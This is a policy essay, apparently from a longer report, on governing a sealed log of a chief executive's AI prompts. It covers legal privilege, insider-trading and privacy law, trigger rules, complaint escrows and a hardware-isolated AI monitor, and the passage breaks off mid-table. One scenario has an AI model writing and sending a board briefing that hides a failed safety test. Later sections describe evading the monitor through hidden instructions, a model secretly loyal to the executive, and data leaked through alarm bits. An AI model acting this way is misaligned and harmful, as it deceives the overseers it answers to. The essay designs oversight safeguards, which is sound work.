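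A judge may need to read a communication to decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies, but the privilege would protect much less if anyone could get a judge to read privileged material simply by alleging fraud. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *United States v. Zolin* (1989). The tax authorities were investigating L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted tapes that the Church claimed were privileged.

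The court held that the party seeking review must first present facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the material may contain evidence that the exception applies. The judge then has discretion over whether to review it. The party can use any lawfully obtained evidence that isn't privileged, including non-privileged parts of the disputed material.

*Zolin* set a fairly low standard for a judge to examine the communications. Removing the privilege takes a stronger showing, which *Zolin* did not define. Some appeals courts require probable cause, and others a reasonable basis, to believe that the client used the lawyer's help for a crime or fraud.

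If nobody has read the log, the initial evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an employee, an email or a false statement to the board. If investigators have already opened some entries, they can use the non-privileged parts to ask a judge to review the rest. They won't need the exception if the company's current board waives the privilege. The exception matters most when the board supports the chief executive or when an outsider is suing.

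### A prompt with advice and a plan to mislead the board

Suppose the general counsel emails the chief executive to say that he must tell the board about a failed safety test before it votes on releasing a new model. He pastes two sentences of her email into the company's own model and tells it to write a briefing that leaves out the test and gives Ana Ruiz, one of the two hostile directors, no reason to ask about it. The model writes the briefing and emails it to the directors on his instruction.

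All of this is in the sealed log, but the parts have different legal status:

| Part of the record | Probably privileged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two pasted sentences | Yes | They repeat a lawyer's confidential advice to the company |
| His instruction to omit the test | No | He isn't asking a lawyer for legal advice |
| The briefing | No | It is a business document for the board |
| The action that emailed it | No | It records a delivery, not legal advice |

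An engineer later tells Ruiz about the test, and the independent directors form a committee to investigate. After a valid trigger, the committee can read everything above because it acts for the company, which owns the privilege. The chief executive might claim that the general counsel was advising him personally, but that claim would fail the *Bevill* test because the advice was about what the company's board needed to know.

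If a regulator asks for the record, the committee could black out the two privileged sentences and hand over the rest. The regulator would learn that he had hidden the test, but not that a lawyer had told him to disclose it. Those two sentences are the best evidence that he knew he was doing something wrong. The committee could waive privilege and release them, but shareholders suing the company would then probably get the advice too.

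Suppose most of the directors support the executive and refuse to waive privilege, and a shareholder sues. The shareholder has the briefing, the test results and the engineer's testimony. That is probably enough under *Zolin* for a judge to read the two sentences privately. It may not be enough to remove the privilege, because the executive ignored the general counsel's advice to disclose the test rather than using her advice to commit fraud.

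The result might be different if he had asked her for technically accurate wording that would keep the directors from asking about the test, and had used her answer. The exception could then apply even if she didn't know his purpose. Either way, privilege wouldn't protect his instruction to the model to leave out the test.

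## Merger talks, personnel matters and private life

A chief executive has many legitimate secrets that legal privilege doesn't cover. On the same day, he might ask the model what a competitor is worth, how to tell his finance chief that she is losing her job, and what a lump in his neck could be. A leak would hurt different people in each case, and the first query might need to stay secret for a few months, the last for the rest of his life.

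### Merger talks

Suppose the AI company is secretly negotiating a merger with Halden, an invented chipmaker. Halden's shares trade in Frankfurt at €40, and the merger would pay its shareholders €52 a share. If the log leaks, anyone who sees it can buy at €40 from people who don't know about the offer. The buying pushes up the price, so the AI company may have to pay more or abandon the merger. If it abandons the merger, whoever bought on the rumour loses money. Lexgo's *EU Listing Act key changes to the Market Abuse Regulation* gives a similar reason for not announcing negotiations very early, which is that preliminary news might mislead investors.

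Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, the talks are probably inside information, meaning precise, unpublished information that would be likely to move a share price significantly if published. Nobody who has it, including staff of private companies, may trade on it, recommend that others trade, or pass it on without a proper reason. The duties to publish inside information and keep lists of insiders fall mainly on companies whose securities trade in the EU, which here means Halden.

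Article 17 requires such a company to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. Until recently, this could apply to each intermediate step in a negotiation. Amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2024) took effect on June 5, 2026. The company now has to disclose only the final event, and must keep the earlier steps confidential until then.

According to *Listing Act* (2026), a summary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, the final event in a merger is the signing of the merger agreement or, if there is no such agreement, the governing body's approval of the draft terms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) adds that if the board has delegated such a decision to the chief executive, his decision counts. His prompt asking for a press release could then be the best evidence of when he made it.

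Even after the final event, the company may delay disclosure if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the information doesn't contrast with its latest public statement on the matter. Eubelius counts interviews and social media posts as statements. If Halden's chief executive told a reporter in May that the company wasn't for sale, Halden can't delay disclosing a merger agreement it signs in June.

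Once a rumour is accurate enough to show that confidentiality has failed, the company loses the right to stay silent and must publish as soon as possible. A leak by one careless reader of the log could therefore force Halden to announce a deal before it has finished negotiating.

### Why every reader becomes an insider

Article 18, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2024), requires Halden and anyone acting for it to each keep an insider list of the people working for them who have access to the inside information. The list must give the reason for each person's access and the date and time they got it. Halden and those acting for it must keep their lists for at least five years and give them to the regulator on request. The standard format reproduced by Better Regulation has a separate section for each piece of inside information, though the EU was due to simplify that format.

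The custodian and the individual key holders probably don't count as insiders, because none of them can read an entry alone. An investigator who reads a decrypted entry about Halden does count as one, even if she was looking for something else. If the AI company also has securities trading in the EU and the merger would move their price, it has to put her on its own insider list.

But if the chief executive's legal department keeps the list, he could infer from unfamiliar new names that somebody is reading his entries. An outside law firm can list its own staff separately, but a company that has someone else maintain its list always keeps a right of access to it. The log's rules should let only the independent directors use that right during an investigation.

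The regulation already has a useful procedure for telling outsiders about a deal. Before sounding out investors, a company can get their consent to receive inside information, warn them not to trade on it or disclose it, and record what it told them and when. It must tell them when the information is no longer inside information, unless it is already public. The same steps should apply to readers of the log. A reviewer who owns Halden shares might reasonably decline the job.

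American law reaches a similar result through court decisions on fraud. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insurance executive told an analyst about a fraud at his old company, and the analyst's clients sold their shares. The Supreme Court held that a tip is unlawful only if the insider breaches a duty for personal benefit, and that the recipient is liable only if he knows or should know of the breach. The analyst wasn't liable, because his informants wanted to expose the fraud. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the court confirmed that an insider benefits personally by giving a tip to a relative who trades on it.

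A log reader who tells her brother about Halden so that he can buy shares would therefore expose them both to liability. If she trades herself, she is liable under *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which covers people who misuse information entrusted to them even if they owe nothing to the company whose shares they buy. For takeovers by tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' stock), an SEC rule generally bars trading even if no breach or benefit is proved.

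Most of the need for this secrecy ends when the companies announce the deal. The parties and the price are then public, and the old valuation prompts are of little use to a trader. Some details remain sensitive, such as the most the buyer would have paid or the next company on its list. Abandoned talks can stay sensitive longer, since the news that Halden was willing to sell might still move its shares, and a confidentiality agreement may bind the parties for years.

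If the talks last five months and the log keeps entries for seven years, the entries need full merger protection for about 6 per cent of that time. The chief executive shouldn't decide when the protection ends, because he could describe an abandoned deal as "under review" for as long as it suited him. Protection could expire after twelve months unless the independent directors renew it.

### Personnel matters

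When a chief executive asks a model about an employee, confidentiality protects the employee as much as the executive. A planned dismissal must stay secret until the person is told, usually for days or weeks, and the reasons remain private afterwards. Pay figures can cause resentment and help a rival recruit, but they are out of date within a few years. A diagnosis remains sensitive indefinitely. Someone who has complained about a manager needs anonymity for as long as that manager can damage their career.

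Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, lets the company use the personal data in these entries only for the purpose for which it was collected or a compatible one. The company therefore can't open a log meant for investigating executives and then use it in pay negotiations. It also can't keep the data longer than the original purpose requires, and keeping an entry for seven years is harder to justify if it describes an employee's depression than if it records an instruction to hide a safety test.

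The company could destroy the keys to health entries sooner than the keys to other entries, but this should need the same outside approval as any other erasure. Otherwise the chief executive could mention somebody's illness in any prompt he wanted erased early.

Employees can also ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. But nobody can search a sealed log for a name. The company could search its readable records, tell the employee that the log exists, and argue that it can't identify her in encrypted text. A regulator might answer that the company chose to make the log unreadable to itself. An index of names would allow the search, but a list of the people the chief executive has been asking the model about is nearly as sensitive as the entries.

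The log's metadata needs protection too. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), an employer obtained thirteen months of roaming records from a man's work phone to check whether he had been at his desk. The employer never saw the content of his calls, and the Ukrainian courts decided that the records weren't personal data. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because the records showed where he was and whom he contacted. By the same reasoning, the custodian's list of times and accounts is probably personal data even if nobody opens an entry.

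### A test for monitoring at work

*Guyvan* applied a test that the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer banned personal use of its equipment and recorded his messages for nine days. When he said he had used the account only for work, the employer produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his fiancée and brother. It later dismissed him.

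The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life, because its courts hadn't properly examined the monitoring. An employer's rules, it held, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts should consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it recorded, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
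- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results only for its stated aim; and
- whether there were adequate safeguards, including against reading content without advance notice that this could happen.

The employee must also be able to challenge the monitoring before a court.

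A sealed log does well on notice and on the number of readers but badly on extent, since it records every request the executive makes while he holds the job. The reasons for monitoring could count for or against it. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the risks cited by a Romanian court, including the loss of trade secrets, as theoretical, because nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had caused any of them. A general fear that executives might misuse models is open to the same criticism. But the trigger supplies a specific reason before anyone reads the log, and less intrusive records, such as session times, wouldn't reveal a plan against two directors. A log with narrow triggers would probably pass, though no court appears to have tested one.

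Advance notice doesn't seem to require a warning on the day the log is opened. Investigators should still record exactly when they read each entry. The European Court of Human Rights criticised the Romanian courts for not establishing whether Bărbulescu's employer had already read his messages when it asked him to explain himself.

The money at stake is small. Bărbulescu received €1,365 for costs and nothing for lost wages. In a Dutch case described in ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), two employees got €2,000 each after their employer used unlawfully obtained private information to justify not renewing their contracts. Neither sum would deter an AI company, so the log's own rules have to provide most of the privacy protection.

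The same test applies when a chief executive asks the model about a lump in his neck. A leak could embarrass his family or expose him to blackmail, and at a listed company, news of a serious diagnosis might move the share price. The company can reduce the intrusion by letting him keep a personal account outside the log, perhaps with another provider, but he could then misuse that account undetected.

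### When the personnel matter is the evidence

In the earlier example, an engineer told Ana Ruiz about the failed safety test. The chief executive might then ask the model to find out which employees had seen the results, and to draft grounds for dismissing the most likely source, the engineer, who has recently been on sick leave. Companies routinely check access records and draft dismissal letters, but these two requests together may be retaliation. The log entry would also contain the engineer's health information.

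If the label "personnel" kept investigators out, a rule meant to protect the engineer's privacy would also protect the chief executive who is trying to fire her. A label should therefore affect who reads an entry first and what that person removes, but a valid trigger should be able to open the entry whatever its label. The first reader would be an independent filter reviewer, who removes what investigators may not see. The reviewer could delete the engineer's diagnosis and replace her name with "Employee A", but leave the chief executive's instructions and their dates. Those dates could show whether he started trying to fire her before or after he learned of the leak.

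Investigators may eventually need the whistleblower's name to compare the draft with her earlier performance reviews. She can consent to sharing it, and probably would. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive generally requires explicit consent before anyone reveals a whistleblower's identity beyond the staff authorised to handle the report, except in some official investigations and court proceedings.

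Queries about directors are harder to sort. A chief executive may legitimately ask how to persuade shareholders to replace a director, Ruiz, but may not ask an agent to search her medical claims for something embarrassing. The filter reviewer can remove what the search found but has to leave the request, because its wording shows whether he was engaged in board politics or abuse. Ruiz shouldn't be the first to read it, even if she sits on the investigating committee.

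### Who marks the sensitive entries

The executive knows best which entries are sensitive and can mark them as he types, but he could also mark everything. The European Court of Human Rights' *Libert v. France* (2018) concerned a railway employee who had added the word "personal" to the name of his work computer's data drive, where his employer found 1,562 pornographic images. The court found no violation of his privacy. French law gives some protection to files marked personal, although according to the BBC's *Porn on computer* the employer can still open them with the employee present or after telling him. But according to the Libert judgment, the French courts held that the railway employee couldn't claim a whole work drive as personal, and that the label "personal data" might simply have meant work files he handled himself.

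The chief executive's labels should be equally specific, such as "my medical results" or the code name of a deal. The system should lock them when it creates the entry, so that he can't relabel a conversation after hearing about an investigation. It should also encrypt them, since a readable "merger" label would reveal to the custodian that a deal was under way.

A lawyer would label the sessions more accurately but would have to read them. Reviewing the chief executive's 640 monthly sessions at two minutes each would take about 21 hours a month and break the seal every day. A company lawyer might also mark too many entries as sensitive to please the chief executive, or warn him which ones look bad. It makes more sense for an independent lawyer to check the labels only after the log has been opened.

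Software at the gateway can flag sensitive entries before encryption without anyone reading them. Suppose 60 of the 640 sessions are sensitive, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 54 sensitive sessions and 29 ordinary ones, and miss six. The chief executive could get a request about the directors wrongly flagged by adding a sentence about his daughter's asthma. He might also pressure the engineers who maintain the software.

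The best arrangement is probably to let the software mark entries first, let the executive add specific labels, and have the filter reviewer check every opened entry, labeled or not. An executive who misused the labels could then delay the investigators but not permanently keep anything from them. The periods below are suggestions, since no law sets them for a sealed log.

| Kind of secret | Duration of protection | Permitted first reader | Removed before anyone else reads |
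|---|---|---|---|
| Merger talks | Until the deal is public or dead, with a review after 12 months | Filter reviewer on any required insider list, with no shares in either company | Parties, price and timing; after announcement, only the buyer's limit and other targets |
| Dismissals and pay | Dismissal plans until the employee knows; reasons while the entry exists; pay for three years | Filter reviewer with no role in the decision | Names, salaries and unrelated performance details |
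| Employees' health | As long as the entry exists | Filter reviewer from outside the company | Diagnosis and treatment, unless the employee consents |
| Complaints and whistleblowing | As long as the entry exists | Filter reviewer independent of everyone named | The complainant's name and identifying details, unless they consent or the law requires disclosure |
| Action against a director or whistleblower | None for the executive's instructions; other people's details keep their own protection | Filter reviewer, never the executive or the target | Health details and bystanders' names |
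| The executive's private life | As long as the entry exists | Filter reviewer from outside the company | Everything that doesn't bear on the trigger |
| Legal advice | Until the owner of the privilege waives it or a court orders release | Independent lawyer acting for the privilege's owner | Privileged passages, before any outsider reads |

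## Triggers: what may open the log, and how machines can screen it unread

Labels and filter reviewers matter only after something has opened the log. A usable trigger has four elements: the event that starts the process, the standard of proof, the person who certifies that the evidence meets that standard, and the entries that the key holders may then decrypt. If the rules omit one of these, somebody will have to supply it during a crisis, and the chief executive will have strong reason to pressure that person.

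Here are two drafts of a trigger for the failed safety test:

| Element | Bad trigger | Good trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Serious concerns" about an executive's conduct | A signed complaint that a covered executive hid a safety test from the board, supported by a document or a second witness |
| Standard of proof | None | Reasonable grounds to believe the complaint |
| Certifier | The board | An outside lawyer, who must rule within five working days |
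| Entries | "The log" | Entries from the executive's and named assistants' accounts, from the date of the test to the board's vote |

Suppose the engineer complains and attaches the test results. Under the good trigger, whether the log is opened doesn't depend on who controls the board. Under the bad trigger, directors who support the chief executive can keep the log closed by saying they have no serious concerns. If his opponents have the majority, they can act on a rumour and read everything, including the merger talks and his question about the lump in his neck.

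The good trigger is still fairly broad. If the test took place on May 4 and the board voted on May 22, it would open about 380 of the chief executive's sessions, assuming his usual 640 a month. The rules can't limit it to sessions about the test, because nobody can search a sealed log by topic, so they have to rely on details that stay readable, such as accounts and dates.

The certifier could be a retired judge. The key holders should appoint her and a deputy, because a chief executive who chose the certifier could keep the log shut without controlling any key holder.

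### Six events that might open the log

The same four elements fit other events. These versions are suggestions:

| Event | Standard of proof | Certifier | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, such as the theft of model weights | The incident happened, whoever caused it | Outside lawyer | Two weeks of entries from executives who could approve access to the weights |
| Corroborated complaint | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Outside lawyer | The accused executive's, for the period in the complaint |
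| Court or regulator's order | Whatever the law requires | A judge | Those the order names |
| Removal for misconduct | A formal vote with stated reasons, and reasonable grounds for them | Outside lawyer | Those from the period of the alleged misconduct |
| Automated alarm | Repeated alarms about one executive | Outside lawyer, after a second check | The flagged sessions |
| Random sampling | None | Custodian, using a public random number | The sessions drawn |

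A court order is the easiest of these triggers for the key holders to verify, because a judge has already weighed the evidence. The rules should list the courts whose orders count. A regulator that wants to open the log should have to persuade a judge first, because otherwise one official could use the log for political leverage.

Removal is a harder case. A dismissed executive may leave behind an agent that is still acting on his instructions, which gives the company a good reason to read the log. But if every dismissal opened the log, his opponents could fire him in order to read it. Krafton fired three people for cause, and the court found that it had no valid cause. A dismissal or resignation should therefore stop anyone from destroying the keys to his entries, but opening the entries should require specific allegations that the certifier finds reasonable.

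### Cockpit voice recorders

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder records the pilots on every flight, but investigators normally listen to the recording only after an accident or serious incident. US regulations in the eCFR require the operator to keep the recording for at least 60 days, or longer if the government asks, after an accident or other occurrence that ends the flight and requires immediate notice to the National Transportation Safety Board.

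This rule separates preserving a record from reading it, and a sealed log could do the same. A single unsupported complaint might block the destruction of any keys for 60 days without letting anyone read an entry.

Once investigators have the recording, the U.S. Code's *Title 49 § 1114* also bars the Safety Board from publishing it. The Board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at its public hearing or, if it doesn't hold one, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

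Someone suing over a crash needs a judge's permission to get the recording. Under *Title 49 § 1154* of the U.S. Code, the judge reviews it in private and must find both that the available transcript doesn't give that party enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary for one. The court must then restrict the recording to that case and to the people who need it there.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also doesn't use voice recordings to impose civil penalties or to take action against certificates such as pilots' licences. It extended this promise in the 1980s to encourage operators to install recorders in planes that weren't legally required to have them.

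A sealed log can't offer executives the same immunity, because it exists partly to hold them responsible. But its rules could forbid investigators from using entries for anything unrelated to the trigger. Someone looking into stolen model weights then couldn't use the log to punish the chief executive over an expenses claim.

A plane crash is also much harder to hide or rename than an incident at an AI company, where the chief executive could describe a theft of model weights as a configuration error. The list of incidents should therefore refer to things that outsiders record, such as a notice to a regulator, an insurance claim, or a custodian's report that sessions are missing from the log.

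Recorders can also lose evidence before anyone needs it. A two-hour cockpit recorder records over its oldest audio, so if something goes wrong at takeoff on a ten-hour flight, that recording is gone by landing. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. An executive's plan may take months to come to light, so a sealed log needs to keep entries for years.

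### Matching complaints

An employee who knows something damaging about the chief executive may wait for someone else to complain first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a remedy, mainly with sexual harassment in mind. A victim deposits a complaint with an intermediary, who forwards it only if at least one other person deposits one against the same individual. Depositors can't tell whether they are first, so a second complaint is less likely to copy the first. Ayres and Unkovic would normally keep deposits secret from the accused until there is a match, because a warning could lead to retaliation.

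They also observe that escrow agents usually have very little discretion. The key holders of a sealed log should have equally little. The certifier judges the evidence, and the key holders check only that her signature is genuine and that the request stays within what she certified.

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, from the non-profit of the same name, that uses encryption to enforce the matching condition. A user identifies the accused by an email address, phone number or social media page. A server helps turn this identifier into a random-looking code without learning whom the user named, and the same identifier always produces the same code.

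The code determines a straight line, and each user's complaint supplies one point on it. This is Shamir's method with a line instead of the parabola, so two complaints are enough to recover the secret needed for decryption. Outside lawyers can then decrypt the matched complaints and advise the users. Callisto's staff never hold a key to the complaints.

In a statement Callisto published, a student described getting a match within months and later learning of several other people whom the same person had harmed. One account isn't enough to tell how often matching succeeds, and Callisto published this one about a week after announcing that it would probably have to close for lack of money. To keep its own complaint escrow from running out of money, a company should pay for it years in advance, as it would for the log's custodian.

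*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, by Arun, Kate and colleagues, lists an employee accusing their employer of corruption among the possible uses of an escrow. But complaints that name the same person are much weaker evidence when everyone in a company has the same chief executive. Suppose 3,000 employees could complain about him, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of filing an unfounded complaint in a given year. At least two of them will file one in 80 per cent of years.

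A match should therefore require more than his name. If the complaints also had to allege the same type of misconduct, out of ten types, in the same month, the chance of an accidental match would fall to about 4 per cent a year. This estimate assumes that unfounded complaints are independent and spread evenly, but a bad news story about him could easily prompt several at once. Ayres and Unkovic expect close calls over whether two complaints are similar enough, and accept that some decisions will be regrettable.

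One person also shouldn't be able to create a match by filing twice. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (2024) describes a way to prevent this without identifying the person. A repeated report produces the same tag as the first, so the system counts only one. The method can't detect two employees who agree to lie, which is another reason for the certifier to look at the evidence.

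Some genuine complaints will never find a match. If only one engineer knows about the safety test, her complaint could stay in escrow forever. Ayres and Unkovic let depositors go to the authorities alone at any time, and the engineer should also be able to take her test results straight to the certifier.

### When the only evidence is in the log

An executive who plans alone with a model may leave nothing for a colleague to report. If the certifier needs evidence to authorise an opening, and all the evidence is in the log, the log will stay shut. I know of no complete solution to this problem, which is probably the most serious weakness of a sealed log.

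A high standard of proof makes the problem worse. If the certifier had to find that misconduct was more likely than not, she would mostly authorise openings that investigators hardly needed. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard, similar to the one in *Zolin* for letting a judge examine disputed material. To keep investigators from browsing under this lower standard, the first certificate could cover only a few days of entries, and they could use what they found to apply for more.

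Outside evidence is also more common than it first appears, because a plan usually has to affect something. For example, the model may email the directors, someone's access may change, or chip-hours may go missing. The chief executive may also confide in someone, as Kim did when he complained to Park about ChatGPT's answer. None of this helps if the executive only asked the model for advice and then acted on it in person.

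The remaining option is to have a machine search the log for evidence without showing the text to anyone. Davidson and colleagues suggest that outside auditors might query AI systems that can't leak confidential information. Their example is a 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues on Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude. Clio is useful background, but a monitor for a sealed log has a different purpose, which is to pick out individual sessions for possible investigation.

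### A monitor that releases only an alarm

The monitor would be an AI model running in protected hardware, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It could work like this:

1. The independent directors, the custodian and the key holders agree on the model, its instructions and what it may release.
2. The hardware loads that software and creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the software.
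3. The custodian compares the hash with the agreed version. If they match, the gateway encrypts a second copy of each session for the monitor, alongside the sealed one.
4. The monitor decrypts the session, reads it together with the executive's recent sessions, and decides whether it looks like misuse.
5. The hardware releases the session number and a single bit, meaning alarm or no alarm.

The signed statement is called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An auditor could confirm which model and scoring rules an agency had used, and that nobody had altered the application or the result, while the rules stayed hidden from applicants. Bicakci stresses that attestation doesn't show that the assessment was fair or correct. In a sealed log,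 it would prove that the agreed monitor had read the question about the two directors, but not that the monitor had judged it correctly.

Letting the monitor output only one bit per session limits leaks but doesn't eliminate them. Over 50,000 sessions, a malicious monitor could leak about six kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 words, by encoding them in its alarms, so several parties have to inspect the software before it runs.

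The monitor also creates a way to decrypt entries without the key holders. Protected hardware has had security flaws, and an attacker who exploited one could read every copy the monitor still held. Deleting its copies after 90 days would limit the damage, but the monitor would then have trouble recognising a plan that took a year.

In principle, secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing the data to one another. In the standard example, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1982, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The key holders could use the same method to jointly run a monitor on log entries that none of them could read.

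Multi-party computation is far too slow for a large language model. Bicakci describes a related technique, computing directly on encrypted data, as impractical at that scale by several orders of magnitude, and says that multi-party computation has similar problems. If encryption made a five-second check 10,000 times slower, each session would take almost 14 hours, and one machine would need 79 years to check 50,000 sessions. For now, multi-party computation suits small tasks such as matching complaints or adding up alarms.

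The executive can also try to manipulate the monitor, since he writes much of what it reads. Bicakci considers applicants who hide instructions in a document, perhaps in white text, for the model to award the highest score. A chief executive could paste in a file with instructions to treat the session as approved legal work. If he can get a copy of the monitor's model, he can test different attempts in private until one works.

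Bicakci's design removes invisible text and scans for suspicious instructions before the model reads a document, then records what it finds. A sealed log's monitor could treat attempted manipulation as grounds for an alarm. The monitor could also pick one of several models at random for each session, so that a trick would have to work on all of them.

### Who controls the monitor

OpenAI built its own monitor for its internal coding agents. That is reasonable for monitoring agents, but a company's own monitor is much less convincing as a check on an executive who runs the company. He could ask for the monitor's instructions to treat boardroom strategy as harmless, or have his account exempted from monitoring. If he had built a secret loyalty to himself into the company's models, a monitor based on one of them might fail to flag him without any visible change to its instructions.

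The monitor should therefore use another developer's model. A rival's model could run in the protected hardware without the rival seeing any entries, though the rival might not want to put its weights there. An open-weight model is easier to obtain and inspect, but it may be less capable than the one the executive is using, and he can practise evading it. The independent directors and the custodian should write the instructions, and the company shouldn't be able to restart the monitor with different ones.

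Davidson and colleagues also suggest having AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The model already receives the executive's prompt, so this wouldn't require a second copy of it. But a helpful-only model might not send an alert, and one secretly loyal to the executive wouldn't. I'd use such alerts to supplement a separate monitor.

Outsiders need a way to check whether the monitor works. Davidson and colleagues recommend that a designated team try to defeat a company's safeguards under realistic conditions. For a sealed log, such a team could plant 100 sessions containing requests for help deceiving the board or getting round security. If the monitor caught 80 of them, its true detection rate on requests like those would probably be between 71 and 87 per cent. It might do worse against an executive more inventive than the team.

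### False alarms

Even a fairly good monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose twenty covered executives hold 50,000 sessions a year, and five of those sessions are bad. The monitor detects 80 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

```
true alarms:  5 × 0.80 = 4
false alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 = about 500
```

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. If every alarm opened a session, people would read roughly ten innocent sessions a week, which might include merger talks, an employee's diagnosis and legal advice.

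There are a few ways to improve on this:

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| A stricter setting that detects 50% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |
| Two monitors must agree, with unrelated mistakes | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
| Two monitors must agree, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 3.2 | 150 | 2% |

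The second monitor helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. That seems unlikely, because two language models will probably both flag a legitimate plan to fend off a hostile takeover. The last row is my guess at a more realistic case, and its 150 false alarms a year are still too many.

The certifier could narrow down the sessions without reading them by asking the monitor a few questions, such as whether a session mentions a director or whether the executive asked the model to hide something. The rules should list the permitted questions in advance and allow only yes or no answers. Otherwise she could ask a hundred questions and gradually reconstruct the conversation.

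Waiting for several alarms about the same person would also help. An executive with average use holds about 208 sessions a month, so he can expect two false alarms. If the log opened only after eight alarms in one month, false alarms alone would open a log about once every three years across all twenty executives. Ten bad sessions in a month would have a 91 per cent chance of opening an executive's log, but a single bad session would have less than a 1 per cent chance.

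The limit has to depend on how much each person uses the model, because the chief executive's 640 sessions would produce six or seven false alarms in an ordinary month. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a month of legitimate takeover work could set off a series of them.

A trigger that waits for repeated alarms is almost useless against a plotter who needs only one bad answer. This fits the warning by Davidson and colleagues that after-the-fact review helps mainly when a plotter needs many. The alternative is to open the log on every alarm, but I doubt that any group of executives would accept having a sealed log read ten times a week.

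### Random sampling

Sampling doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement or on anyone's complaint. The custodian picks, say, 2 per cent of sessions at random, which is 1,000 out of 50,000, and a person reads them. The chance of picking at least one bad session depends heavily on how many there are:

```
5 bad sessions:  1 − 0.98^5  = 10%
50 bad sessions: 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%
```

The custodian would have to sample about 13 per cent of sessions, or some 6,500, to have an even chance of finding at least one of five bad sessions. The reader would also have to recognise it as bad, though it may look innocent by itself.

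Ayres and Unkovic mention a much older use of random checks as a trigger. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1971 about a Denver addiction clinic where a patient could leave a letter confessing to cocaine use. A doctor, for example, might address his letter to the state medical board. The clinic tested patients on a random schedule and would send the letter if it found cocaine.

Random testing works better for cocaine than for model use, because one drug test can reveal what a patient took over several days, while reading one of the chief executive's sessions reveals nothing about the others he held that day. With random sampling, people also read a thousand sessions a year without grounds for suspicion, twice as many as the single monitor falsely flags.

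I would therefore leave sampling by human readers out of the first version. If executives later agree to it, the custodian should draw each sample after the entries are in the log, using a random number published by an outside body. This prevents executives from knowing in advance which sessions will be read, and the custodian from picking the ones it is curious about.

### Changing the triggers

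A chief executive who can't control the key holders or the certifier may try to change the triggers instead. Neither he nor the full board should be able to do this alone. The independent directors could propose an amendment, with the approval of at least three of the five key holders. The company would then notify the custodian, the certifier and every covered executive, and the change would take effect 90 days later.

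The notice gives people a chance to ask why someone wants the change now. The delay makes an amendment much less useful to an executive facing an emergency he caused. If he hears on Monday that the engineer has complained, he can't abolish the trigger for hidden safety tests by Friday. No amendment should affect a complaint already filed.

Notice and delay aren't enough to protect entries that already exist. A board that had turned against the chief executive could add a broad trigger, wait 90 days and read things he wrote under the old rules. A friendly board could instead shield everything he had done. Each entry should therefore remain under the triggers that applied when the system created it. The software can include a hash of the current rules in every entry so the key holders can check which version applies. They may have to keep track of several versions, which is a good reason not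 to amend the rules more than about once a year.

The 25-hour recorder rule is an example of slow, public change. According to AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*, the FAA first proposed it in 2023, and its deadlines for different kinds of aircraft run to 2029. The final version, which appeared in February 2026, covers only newly manufactured planes, much as a new trigger would cover only new log entries.

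An AI company can't spend years on every amendment, because a new model may allow a kind of misuse that nobody had listed. The certifier could immediately approve a temporary trigger for new entries. The trigger would lapse after 90 days unless the directors and key holders adopted it. There should be no fast route for removing a trigger.

The same restrictions should apply to the monitor's instructions, since anyone who can edit the instructions can decide what sets off an alarm. Replacing the monitor's model could be quicker, if the new one catches at least as many planted sessions as the old one and raises no more false alarms.

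## Opening the log: who reads, in what order and under what limits

Suppose the AI company is still negotiating its secret merger with Halden, the invented chipmaker. The chief executive emails draft merger papers to four colleagues and accidentally leaves a page of a model's answer at the end. The page explains how to move the power to dismiss him from the board to a committee he would chair. It suggests putting the change in an annex on closing arrangements, where the directors are unlikely to look. One of the four, Leo Brandt, reports that the chief executive has asked a model how to strip the board of its powers. The board will vote on the papers in three weeks.

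The page contains the model's answer but not the question. The chief executive may have asked for a way to deceive the directors, or he may have asked something innocent about smaller boards and got more than he wanted. The sealed log could settle this, but it also contains the merger price, the company's legal advice and everything else he asked that week. An opening could run as follows, though the deadlines are only suggestions:

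| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
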